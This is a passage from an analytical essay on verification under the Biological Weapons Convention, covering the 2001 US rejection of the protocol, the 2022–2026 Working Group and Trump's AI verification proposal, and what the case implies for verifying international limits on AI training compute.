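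The vote shows that Russia had persuaded almost nobody, but it produced no independent findings about the laboratories. Under the composite text, Russia could have requested a facility investigation, which needed a majority of the Executive Council members voting. It might well have lost that vote too. If it had won, up to 25 international investigators could have gone to a laboratory, and Ukraine, if innocent, would have had a report to show undecided governments. Russia had originally wanted the protocol to leave such decisions to the Security Council alone. In 2022 it had to rely on the Security Council, which rejected its request.

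### Verification returns to the agenda

Six weeks later, on 16 December 2022, the Ninth Review Conference reached a consensus that few had expected in a year of war. It created a Working Group, open to all members, to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". Compliance and verification was one of the group's seven subjects, alongside cooperation under Article X, scientific developments, confidence-building measures, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and institutions and finance. The United States did not get everything it proposed but considered the result a step forward, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

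Like the 1994 mandate, the new one used the word "possible", tied verification to technology sharing, and required consensus. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years, and the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025. Its task was smaller than the Ad Hoc Group's because it had to produce only recommendations, not a finished treaty text.

CBW Events reported that in August 2025 delegates agreed on the broad outline of a verification system. Governments would collect information and declare it to an international body, which would evaluate it. Most delegates also accepted the need for a way to investigate alleged attacks. Delegates did not agree on what should follow an unsatisfactory declaration, or on how much confidence in compliance was enough. A few wanted to start from the results of VEREX and the protocol talks, and others preferred to start from scratch.

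Many delegations therefore supported a second working group that would deal only with compliance and verification. The support unit estimated that 20 days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000, roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's annual budget. That implies a budget of about $2 million for a treaty with nearly 190 members. By comparison, the United States was giving its biodefence development agency, BARDA, about $1 billion a year.

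### Trump's proposal for an AI system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". He said that reckless experiments abroad had caused the Covid-19 pandemic and that many countries were still doing very risky research (Washington Times, 2025).

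The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The Trench infers from Trump's delivery that he read the part about the treaty from a prepared text, so his administration had probably approved it. Diplomats in Geneva heard a rumour that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed late in the drafting to include it. If true, that would explain why neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

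The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, quickly welcomed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the treaty's members to use the political opening instead of dwelling on the details. This was sensible advice, since an American president had spoken in favour of verification after Washington had opposed it for more than two decades, but other governments needed some details before they could negotiate.

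The fullest explanation came on 15 December, at a lunchtime event that the American delegation held in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could strengthen the treaty and "possibly support eventual verification measures". He suggested several uses:

- helping governments to complete and improve their yearly returns
- flagging research that might be a problem
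- monitoring supply chains, detecting incidents and tracing who was responsible
- screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most of these would help a government manage its own laboratories or respond to an attack, and few would let one state check another. DiNanno returned to verification in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. Officials from three other departments described AI tools for medicine and disease monitoring. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how to test an AI verification system and keep people's confidence in it. That December, the United States also gave the Working Group no paper on the proposal.

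### What new techniques could add

Techniques other than AI have also improved since 2001, and some bear on Mahley's objections. He said that there were too many relevant sites to list and that random visits would rarely reach one that was violating the treaty. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day. Companies and laboratories leave scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and trade records online. VEREX considered satellites and the surveillance of publications in 1993, but analysts then had to do most of the reading themselves. Software can now compare these sources with a government's declarations and find discrepancies, such as a large fermenter that was bought but never declared.

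To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the world has 10,000 relevant sites, that 5 of them are guilty, and that a program flags 80 per cent of the guilty sites and 2 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag 4 guilty sites and about 200 innocent ones. A visit to a flagged site would then have a 1 in 51 chance of reaching a guilty one, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a visit to a site chosen at random.

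That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, but it leaves 204 sites to investigate, and the draft protocol allowed only 120 visits of all kinds a year. Someone would still have to visit the sites, gain access and recognise a violation. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, from the Georgetown Security Studies Review, likewise concludes that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, though it could improve how they collect, compare and interpret information.

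Nobody knows the software's real error rates, and they would be hard to measure. The world has uncovered too few secret state programmes to test the software on, and a government that knew what it looked for could avoid it. Closed societies also publish less than open ones, so the software might find more to question in the United States than in North Korea. This would repeat the imbalance that Mahley expected from random visits. Some delegations raised concerns about open sources in August 2025, although CBW Events notes that nobody distinguished between kinds of source.

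Genetic sequencing would be most useful once investigators were inside a building. The FBI waited years for tests that could tell stocks of one anthrax strain apart. Scientists can now read a bacterium's whole genome within days, using portable equipment. A team could swab a fermenter and compare any DNA with what the plant's operators said they made. This partly answers the American objection that violators would clean up before investigators arrived, since traces of DNA can survive cleaning that kills the microbes. But bleach destroys both, so a careful violator could still remove the evidence.

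Sequencing also strengthens one of the old objections. A production microbe's genome can be among a company's most valuable secrets, and the draft protocol barred sampling during visits for this kind of reason. The equipment could be set to report only matches with a list of dangerous agents, which would protect an ordinary company's secrets. But a new or heavily modified microbe might not match anything on the list. When the Working Group met in August 2026, its chairman mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature.

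None of these techniques can establish what a material is for. Sequencing can show that a laboratory holds the Ames strain of anthrax, but USAMRIID held that strain lawfully for vaccine research. AI could assemble more evidence of purpose by comparing a laboratory's purchases, staff and publications over many years. Supporters of the protocol hoped that declarations and visits would provide such evidence. Like declarations and visits, AI would work best against a large programme.

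Trump's proposal also raises a problem of trust. If an American system accused a country using data that the country could not examine, the accusation would be no easier to check than those Bolton made in 2001. An international body could run a system whose data and methods were open to every member, but the members would first have to create that body and agree on what information to give it.

### What the members are still arguing about

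The Working Group's draft report of October 2025 recommended a new group on compliance and verification, which would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. The methods should be able to provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance", a demanding standard because VEREX had found no measure that could reliably show whether a state was cheating. The draft also encouraged governments to hold trial visits with industry, as the Harvard Sussex quarterly had proposed in 2001, and would have raised the support unit's staff to seven.

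The group failed to finish by its deadline in December 2025. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that one delegation, which he did not name, might have been using up time instead of openly blocking agreement, or might simply have wanted a better text. The annual meeting that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

Progress was quicker in 2026. During the February session, the share of the text that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. It reached 93.5 per cent by the end of the next session (17 to 21 August), according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures measure how much of the wording was agreed, and agreement on each paragraph lapses if the group does not adopt the whole text. Tóth had called the 2001 draft declaration "95% ready" on the day that year's conference collapsed.

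By February 2026 all the members accepted that there should be a verification group. They disagreed about what it should do, and about other parts of the package on which its creation depends:

| Dispute | One position | The other position |
|---|---|---|
| What verification should cover | United States: only the ban on weapons (Article I) and the duty to destroy existing ones (Article II) | Many others: more of the treaty, including, for some, technology sharing under Article X |
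| Whether measures must be legally binding | Some states: verification cannot work otherwise | Others: a mixture of binding and voluntary measures; the United States questioned the wording in August |
| Export refusals and sanctions | Exporters, including the United States, France, Germany and Australia: governments keep control of their exports | Cuba, Iran, China, Belarus and others: protection against restrictions |
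| How the new bodies should decide | Russia and a few others: by consensus | Others: one state should not be able to stop all work |
| Money for technical cooperation | United States: objected to wording that allows donors from outside the treaty | Everyone else who spoke: allow them, so that the European Union can pay |
| Choice of scientific advisers | United States: no reference to balance between regions or between men and women | Spain, Panama, Uganda and others: keep those references |

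CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft report in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely, including on the BWC. In August 2025 Iran had insisted that the group deal with every subject equally, while others wanted to adopt the easier parts first. Russia also objects to outside experts speaking at meetings, and wants the members to consider its proposal that states report their military laboratories abroad.

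But the daily reports do not support blaming those two countries alone. The United States was alone in its position on the fund and on the choice of advisers. Its position on Articles I and II also has a drawback, because it would leave out the ban on helping others to get biological weapons. The American argument against including Article X is reasonable, since checking whether a rich country shared enough technology is a different job from looking for weapons. However, many developing countries still see cooperation as what they receive in return for accepting inspections, as they did in the 1990s.

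Export controls may be the hardest dispute to settle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from an American non-profit, describes them as still deeply contested after the August session. India, which led small-group talks on the subject, said both sides had made concessions, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. Minutes later, delegations could not agree on whether a body "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation.

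The August talks went better on verification. Delegates used language from Article I to describe what the new group would discuss, and agreed on almost all of its list of topics. On the Thursday of that week, they still disagreed about legally binding measures.

### Five days in December

After the August session, the Working Group had five negotiating days left. The UN disarmament office's page for the last session, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, gives the dates as 7 to 11 December 2026, so the outcome was still open in the first days of December. The members' annual meeting is due to follow from 14 to 16 December and to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

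Even a success in December would not bring inspections soon. The Review Conference would still have to approve the verification group, which under the October 2025 draft would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Unless the members called a special conference earlier, they would first consider the group's proposals 31 years after the United States rejected the protocol. Any binding agreement would then need ratification.

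Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and the members would be back where they were in 2021. Guthrie thinks that many governments would then refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Some individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no article on technology sharing to bargain over. That could help investigate attacks, but it would not cover a secret programme whose weapons had not yet been used.

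The existing procedure for investigating attacks is also in dispute. On 20 October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the UN secretary-general to review the rules of his mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). The signatories pointed out that nobody had updated the mechanism's core principles since 1990, which is a fair reason to review them. However, some delegations had said in August 2025 that they did not want anything to affect the mechanism until a verification system was in force. A review could modernise the mechanism, or give states that dislike investigations a chance to restrict it.

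## Why the attacks did not bring verification back

When the Review Conference opened in November 2001, many governments thought the anthrax letters had strengthened the case for a better treaty. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned delegates, in a message that Rissanen quotes, that missing this opportunity would deepen the crisis in disarmament diplomacy. A year later Pearson and Sims wrote that the United States had missed it. They thought other countries had felt such sympathy after the attacks that they would have welcomed American proposals if Washington had developed them.

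The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, before anyone had posted the anthrax letters, and the letters did not change its position. Some explanations account for only one of these facts.

Writers at the time stressed different causes. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, says the US government had expected attacks for years and saw its concerns confirmed. Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* puts more weight on the Bush administration's hostility to multilateral talks. The table lists these two explanations and six others.

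| Explanation | Who argues for it | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was already made, and the shock strengthened existing views | Zanders and colleagues, in part | The same American reasons before and after the letters, held more firmly |
| Terrorists replaced states as the main threat, and a treaty between states reaches them poorly | Implied by Bush's proposals of November 2001 | New measures aimed at individuals, and less concern with hostile governments |
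| Nobody can verify a ban on biological weapons at an acceptable cost | Mahley, Tauscher, Ward | The same objection from presidents who disagreed about other treaties |
| Biodefence agencies and companies had secrets to protect | Rosenberg, for biodefence; Zanders and colleagues, as an additional reason | Opposition mainly to inspections on American soil |
| The administration distrusted treaties in general | Meier, in part | Rejection of unrelated treaties, and a new policy under a new president |
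| The sender was unknown and then appeared to be an American | Mostly a view in hindsight | Policy that changed as the investigation did |
| Other states would have blocked agreement anyway | Ward | Deadlock with or without the American rejection |
| Defence spending gives voters visible protection and needs no other country's consent | A general argument about politics | Quick money for defences, whatever happened to the treaty |

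### The American case before and after the letters

If the letters had made American officials reconsider the protocol, their reasons for opposing it should have changed between July and November. Zanders and colleagues sort the objections under seven headings, mostly from statements that officials made in July. Terrorists do not appear under any of them, although the same chapter says that Washington also thought the protocol inadequate against terrorism. By November the order of threats had changed. Rissanen reports that Bolton put al-Qaeda first and Iraq second, ahead of the other countries on his list.

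He made nearly the same argument against the protocol as Mahley had in July, that it would not stop a government that meant to cheat. Some of the remedies, such as codes of ethics, were also old, but Mahley had not mentioned criminal laws, laboratory security rules or UN investigations among the examples he gave reporters that month.

There is also no sign that the administration reconsidered the protocol in between. In the weeks before the conference, Mahley and Avis Bohlen, the assistant secretary for arms control, toured allied capitals to win support for the alternatives. When the allies learned that Bolton meant to accuse countries by name, they tried to talk the Americans out of it, but according to Zanders and colleagues, the allies only got the passage shortened.

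The American position did harden. In July the United States had not challenged the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which may be why most governments reacted mildly. In December it asked the conference to end the mandate, and the following September it opposed any further meetings before 2006. This hardening is consistent with the shock having strengthened existing views, but the December demand may instead have been a later step in a plan that predated the letters. In January 2002 Bolton spoke of a strategy to stop "the momentum" of the seven-year negotiation, and Zanders and colleagues trace that strategy to the policy review of spring 2001.

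The dates strongly support the first half of this explanation, that the decision came before the attack, but they support the second half less well. The reasons for the July decision still matter, because the timing does not explain why it was made.

### Four presidents and two kinds of weapon

General distrust of treaties is hard to distinguish from doubts about verification in biology by looking at 2001 alone. A longer period makes this easier, because the United States also dealt with chemical inspections in those years.

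| President | Chemical inspections | Biological inspections |
|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush (1989–1993) | Completed and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention | Blocked negotiations in 1991 |
| Bill Clinton (1993–2001) | Won Senate approval in 1997 | Negotiated, despite doubts about verification |
| George W. Bush (2001–2009) | Stayed in the convention | Rejected the protocol in 2001 |
| Barack Obama (2009–2017) | Stayed in the convention | Declined to revive the talks in 2009 |

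The first row is the most useful because it shows that officials could reject biological verification without objecting to inspections as such. The elder Bush's officials refused to negotiate on it, yet a year later they finished a chemical treaty with the most intrusive inspections that governments had yet agreed. Obama's officials also refused to return to the protocol, four months before he signed a nuclear treaty with Russia that included on-site inspections. Doubts about biological verification therefore lasted through administrations with very different views of arms control. Clinton's row shows that a president could negotiate despite such doubts.

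Some of the protocol's critics in 2001 had a record of supporting inspections. Amy Smithson, a researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington, had gone from office to office in the Senate in 1997 answering questions about the chemical treaty (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini 1997, *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). In May 2001 she published a report on the draft protocol, based on exercises with experts. According to Zanders and colleagues, she found that the drafters had tried so hard to spare companies inconvenience that visits would often end in an ambiguous result, which could hurt an honest company more than a thorough inspection would. A month later Michael Moodie, who had helped to negotiate the chemical treaty, also judged the protocol inadequate. But a report like Smithson's is a reason to write a stronger protocol, whereas Mahley had rejected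 the whole approach.

There is also good evidence of a wider distrust. In April 1997 two former defence secretaries, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, urged the Senate to reject the chemical treaty. Senator Jesse Helms reminded his colleagues of this in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and summed up the opponents' case that the treaty was not global, could not be verified and would not work. By 2001 Cheney was vice president and Rumsfeld was defence secretary again.

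The new administration also rejected other international agreements. In March 2001 it abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. On 13 December, six days after the Geneva conference broke up, Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In May 2002 his government told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court. That same month, however, Bush signed a treaty with Russia that reduced deployed nuclear warheads but had no inspection rules of its own. He seems to have objected more to agreements that restricted the United States or exposed it to outside judgement than to treaties in general.

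Distrust of arms control alone does not easily explain the July decision. Colin Powell had supported the chemical treaty in 1997, yet as secretary of state he accepted the recommendation to oppose the biological protocol. Officials with different views of arms control could agree on the rejection because they shared doubts about biological verification. The Clinton administration had similar doubts but kept negotiating, and the wider distrust helps to explain why the Bush administration stopped.

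### Secrets, and whose laboratories inspectors would enter

On 8 November 2002, three days before the Review Conference resumed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which the United States had helped to draft. The resolution gave UN inspectors immediate access to any site in Iraq, including suspected biological weapons sites. The United States was demanding these inspections in Iraq but refusing to discuss biological inspections that would apply to all countries.

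One good reason for this was that Iraq was under more suspicion than any other country. But the difference also suited the US government, which did not want foreigners in its own laboratories. In May 2002 Bush asked the Senate to approve wider international inspections of American nuclear sites, under an agreement that let the United States exclude anything of direct importance to its national security, an exemption broader than any in the draft protocol.

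Zanders and colleagues call Washington's unwillingness to open its secret biodefence projects to scrutiny an "additional reason" for the rejection, which seems about right. George H. W. Bush's administration had refused to negotiate in 1991, six years before the first of the three projects disclosed in 2001 began. Secrecy about those projects therefore cannot have been necessary for an American refusal, though it may have made the later one firmer.

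Commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation. Chemical companies also had processes to protect, but they lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Congressional Record (1997), the heads of 53 of them warned in 1996 that the industry could lose its standing as the world's preferred supplier if the United States stayed out of the treaty, and many in the industry put the likely loss at $600 million a year. No drug company faced a loss like that in 2001, because there was no finished protocol for the United States to stay out of.

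Concerns about secrecy are also hard to separate from doubts about verification, because access that helps an inspector recognise a violation also exposes a compliant laboratory's secrets. Nobody can say how much each concern influenced American officials.

### Terrorists, the sender and the voters

After the attacks, American policy turned towards individuals. The list of measures Bush proposed in November 2001 began with criminal laws. Pearson and Sims record that in June 2002 the foreign ministers of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, included the prosecution of biological weapons crimes in their recommendations on counter-terrorism.

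But the administration still worried about states. Bolton accused six of them, and within sixteen months of his speech the United States had invaded one, Iraq, partly over its supposed biological weapons. Concern about terrorism was also compatible with support for treaties. In April 2002 the European Union published its own response to the terrorist threat, which included plans to fill gaps in multilateral agreements.

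A treaty can also work against terrorists indirectly, through the laws it requires its members to pass. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* reports that Japanese police knew of the plot before the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, but had no legal power to search for the chemicals or seize them. The draft biological protocol would have required members to pass criminal laws, as the chemical treaty does. The new fear of terrorists therefore does not explain well why the United States refused the protocol, though it explains much of what the United States proposed instead.

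The sender's identity explains very little. The FBI still did not know who had sent the letters when the United States asked for an end to the mandate. American policy hardened again in September 2002, a few weeks after the investigation of Steven Hatfill became public, but officials gave a different reason and nothing connects the two events. Japan responded to the Tokyo attack by joining the chemical treaty, even though the perpetrators were Japanese. If the FBI had traced the anthrax to a foreign government, American policy might have been different, but Washington could as easily have chosen war as inspections.

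Spending was politically easier than the protocol because a president needed only Congress's approval to buy vaccine, while bringing a protocol into force required consensus in Geneva and then 67 votes in the Senate. The money came quickly, but this is weak evidence about officials' motives, since they would also have spent it if they had simply thought vaccine more useful.

Besides, a government can maintain defences and join treaties at the same time. In 1997 the United States was already spending about $500 million a year on chemical and biological defences, and an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1997) noted that the Senate's conditions for approving the chemical treaty included keeping those defences strong. In a poll that Krepon and colleagues cite, 84 per cent of 1,000 adults supported the treaty. Helms thought most of them knew nothing about it, and he was probably right, but if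 so they were not pressing their senators to choose defences over treaties.

### Would other states have blocked it anyway?

Ward argues that blaming the United States let other governments hide their own part in the failure. He points out that several negotiators represented countries suspected of breaking the treaty. Throughout the 1990s, the US government had reported concerns about China, Iran and Russia to Congress. Such governments might well have rejected strong investigations, and the consensus rule would have let any one of them block an agreement.

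This may be a good forecast of what would have happened to the protocol, but it does not explain American behaviour. If officials in Washington had been sure that Iran or Russia would block the text, they could have stayed silent in July and let someone else take the blame. One possible answer, from Ward's account, is that the Western allies might have given way and accepted a harmful protocol. But then other states would not have blocked agreement, and the United States was acting to prevent it.

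After the letters, China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan all asked for the talks to resume, but nobody found out what they would have conceded. Bolton claimed, without naming any, that many governments that criticised the United States in public shared its reservations in private. Zanders and colleagues agree that several countries had some of the same concerns, but say they were still willing to negotiate.

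### The Tokyo attack and the chemical treaty

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands. On 24 April 1997 the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. At first sight, the Tokyo attack helped an inspection treaty in a way that the anthrax letters did not.

The dates do not support much of this. According to *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997), diplomats completed the text on 3 September 1992, two and a half years before the attack, and Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. The senators could attach conditions, but they did not have to negotiate a treaty.

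Even so, the Senate came close to rejecting the Chemical Weapons Convention after the Tokyo attack. The White House withdrew the treaty on 12 September 1996, eighteen months after the attack and in the week of the planned vote, because it did not have the votes. In the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), Senator Claiborne Pell describes a "barrage of criticism" in the weeks before the withdrawal. The week of the withdrawal, a magazine writer quoted by Krepon and colleagues in a footnote had expected the treaty to pass, partly because a senator who opposed it might look soft on terrorism, but that risk did not persuade enough senators to support it.

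Parachini, who coordinated a coalition of groups that supported the treaty, lists what changed between the near defeat and the final vote:

- The 1996 election was over, so Republicans could support the treaty without handing Clinton a victory during the campaign.
- Clinton's new foreign policy team made ratification a priority and presented it as a bipartisan cause.
- Military leaders and the chemical industry campaigned for it.
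- Senator Joseph Biden took over as the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee and negotiated well with Helms, its chairman.
- The White House accepted 28 conditions and agreed to a reorganisation of foreign policy agencies that Helms had long wanted.
- Bob Dole, who had helped to sink the treaty in 1996 as the Republican presidential candidate, endorsed it, as did Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate.
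- There was a deadline. Hungary had become the 65th country to ratify on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States.

The Tokyo attack is not on his list, but supporters of the chemical weapons treaty did cite it. On 16 April 1997 Senator Byron Dorgan described the attack to the Senate and asked why the Senate had not followed Japan, whose parliament had approved the treaty within a month of the attack (Congressional Record, *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, 1997). The Federation of American Scientists says that Japan took up to six months. The two accounts probably refer to different steps, since Japan did not formally ratify the treaty until September 1995.

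Carl Levin, who spoke right after Dorgan, argued on military grounds. He pointed out that the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons, so the treaty would oblige other countries to do the same, and that all the Joint Chiefs supported it. Helms also talked about terrorism when he opened the final debate a week later, but he meant governments such as Libya and Syria, which he thought the treaty would not affect.

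In his *Statement on the Anniversary of the Sarin Gas Attack in Tokyo, Japan*, Clinton (1997) urged ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), two years after the attack. On the same day Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the treaty, introduced a bill on chemical and biological threats. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Kyl bill no alternative to CWC* that the bill would restrict only the United States. The Los Angeles Times, which favoured the treaty, conceded that the Tokyo attack had shown it offered no "absolute guarantees". Four years before the anthrax letters, politicians were already drawing opposite lessons from a terrorist attack, and some preferred national laws.

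The attack gave supporters an extra argument and may have moved a few votes, but it did not decide ratification. The deadline looks much more important, and it existed because 65 other countries had already ratified the treaty. The United States would have lost money and an early seat on the treaty's governing council by staying out. In August 2001, supporters of the biological protocol decided not to proceed without the United States, which therefore faced no deadline and had little to lose by refusing.

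The comparison is limited because the two cases differ in the weapon, the president, the country attacked and the state of the text, and no one can isolate the effect of each difference.

### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a more general account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He observed that specialists often work on proposals for years before anyone in power wants them. Then a disaster, an election or a scheduled decision briefly makes leaders willing to act, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window seldom stays open long enough to invent a solution, so people with a proposal ready present it as the answer to the new problem. A crisis therefore tends to help proposals that already have influential sponsors, and these may not be the ones that would best have prevented it.

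In the autumn of 2001, biodefence had sponsors in several American agencies, whose plans needed only money. The protocol was also ready, in that Tóth's 210-page draft had no brackets marking disputed wording. But its sponsors were foreign governments, private groups and former officials, none of whom could put it before the president.

The protocol had also lost a possible sponsor. Parachini writes that in 1995 and 1996 the most senior official who consistently championed the chemical treaty was John Holum, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The reorganisation that Helms won in 1997 moved the agency into the State Department, and by 2001 it no longer existed. This loss may have made little difference, because Holum had needed help from more powerful people to get the chemical treaty through.

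Kingdon's idea explains how one shock could produce billions of dollars and several new laws but no treaty, without anyone choosing between them. It also draws attention to what was ready before the attack. It mostly restates the claim that the letters strengthened existing preferences, but adds that a preference has an effect only if someone has the power to act on it.

One case cannot show that the protocol stayed abandoned because it lacked a sponsor. It had no sponsor in the administration because officials objected to it, and those objections alone might explain the outcome. The sponsor explanation is also easy to adjust to fit the facts. After the Tokyo attack, the chemical treaty had a finished text and a president who supported it, yet the Senate took two years to approve it. The delay could be explained by saying that Clinton had not tried hard enough until 1997, but that is an easy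 judgment to make once the result is known. A proper test would need many crises, with each proposal's sponsors identified before anyone knew the outcome.

### How the explanations rank

As answers to why the letters did not change American policy, the explanations rank as follows, from the best supported to the worst:

1. **The decision was already made.** The July rejection, the unchanged core argument and the lack of any review in the autumn all support this. Whether the shock also hardened American views is less certain.
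2. **Doubts about verifying biology.** They have the longest record, from 1991 to 2009, and explain better than anything else why the United States treated biological and chemical inspections differently.
3. **Distrust of treaties that bind the United States.** This best explains the change from Clinton to Bush, but not the refusals of 1991 and 2009.
4. **Biodefence secrets.** Officials admitted to this motive, but the United States had refused before the secret projects began.
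5. **The turn towards terrorism.** It shaped the American alternatives more than the refusal.
6. **The political appeal of spending.** It fits the speed of the money, with no direct evidence of what officials or voters were thinking.
7. **Other states' demands.** They might have sunk the protocol later, but they do not explain why the United States moved first.
8. **The unknown or domestic sender.** The dates are against it.

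The order of the second, third and fourth reasons is a judgement about the whole period from 1991 to 2009. Nobody can separate them for July 2001 alone, because the same officials held all three views and expressed them in a single decision. The fifth and sixth reasons are hard to separate because fear of terrorists and a wish to reassure voters would both have led to vaccine orders and new laws at home.

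## What the case implies for agreements on AI

Writers looking for precedents for an international agreement on AI often cite the BWC, usually as a warning. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the BWC with four other arrangements, covering nuclear energy, nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons and exports. The paper concludes that inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies, that the lack of verification undermined the BWC, and that an AI agreement will probably need verification too.

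The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published the paper a week before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. The paper argues that the Soviet Union used the BWC as cover while honest members complied, and that a binding AI agreement would invite the same cheating. The 1922 naval treaty could at least limit the tonnage of battleships, but AI has no comparable measure, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks the same as one that keeps them. The institute therefore wants the two governments to talk but sign nothing binding.

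Both agree that an unverified AI agreement would be weak, but they disagree about whether anyone could verify one. The Soviet case can't settle that, because the BWC had no inspectors for the Soviet Union to deceive. R Street's point about who loses is stronger for AI than it was for biology. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 because its military thought them useless, so Soviet cheating did not leave it without a weapon it wanted, whereas both the United States and China want advanced AI very much.

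Wasil and colleagues mention the American rejection of the protocol only briefly and attribute it to concern about proprietary information. The United States had more than 35 objections, and its doubts about whether inspections could work at all mattered more than that concern. An AI agreement that protected trade secrets perfectly would still have to overcome those doubts.

A third lesson of the BWC is that a treaty can keep its members for half a century without giving them a way to settle who is obeying it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a BWC member can withdraw on three months' notice and that none has. Yet the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States.

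### A limit that inspectors could count

NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) defends the BWC's purpose test because the test can adapt to any new technology, but says the treaty's critical weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove, which has left the treaty without verification. An AI agreement could avoid that weakness by using a numerical threshold instead of a purpose test.

Suppose that governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, to train one AI model. Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Suppose also that one AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The largest legal training run would then take:

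10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The limit equals about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach it, and someone with 100 chips about eighty. The single room that worried critics of the protocol would therefore be of little use to someone trying to break this rule. A biologist, by contrast, can grow a small starter culture into a large stock within days.

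The sites would also be easier to list than Mahley's thousands of biological ones, because far fewer buildings hold thousands of advanced AI chips and only a few companies can make those chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 29,000 of them need more than 40 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from satellites or an electricity company. But a government could spread the chips over several sites or put them in a data centre with a legal purpose.

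*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Such a state could afford the chips for a hidden site, which would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each. Obtaining them unnoticed would be harder, especially for a country that imports its chips. China is trying to build its own supply, but Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks it is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

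### Telling a forbidden run from a permitted one

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. The same 29,000 chips could train one forbidden model, train ten smaller permitted ones, or answer customers' questions. This dual-use problem is milder than in biology, because inspectors would need to know what the chips calculated and for how long, but not the purpose.

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They divide the job into four checks:

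- that the declared computing really produced the declared models
- that those models meet the agreed rules
- that developers have accounted for all the work in known data centres
- that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips

They conclude that governments could eventually carry out these checks in six largely independent ways, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested. The table covers those six methods and two other common proposals, chip registration and data-centre inspection.

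| Proposal | What it could detect | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Sales records and some export licences, but no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site | Precedents in nuclear and chemical treaties, but none for AI |
| Records kept by the chips themselves | Work that differs from the developer's declaration | Some chips have suitable security features, but not yet a secure system for verification |
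| Network taps, devices that read the data passing between chips | The same, without replacing the chips | Mostly designs |
| Power meters combined with checks on training logs | False logs, and computing that the logs leave out | Research methods with unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
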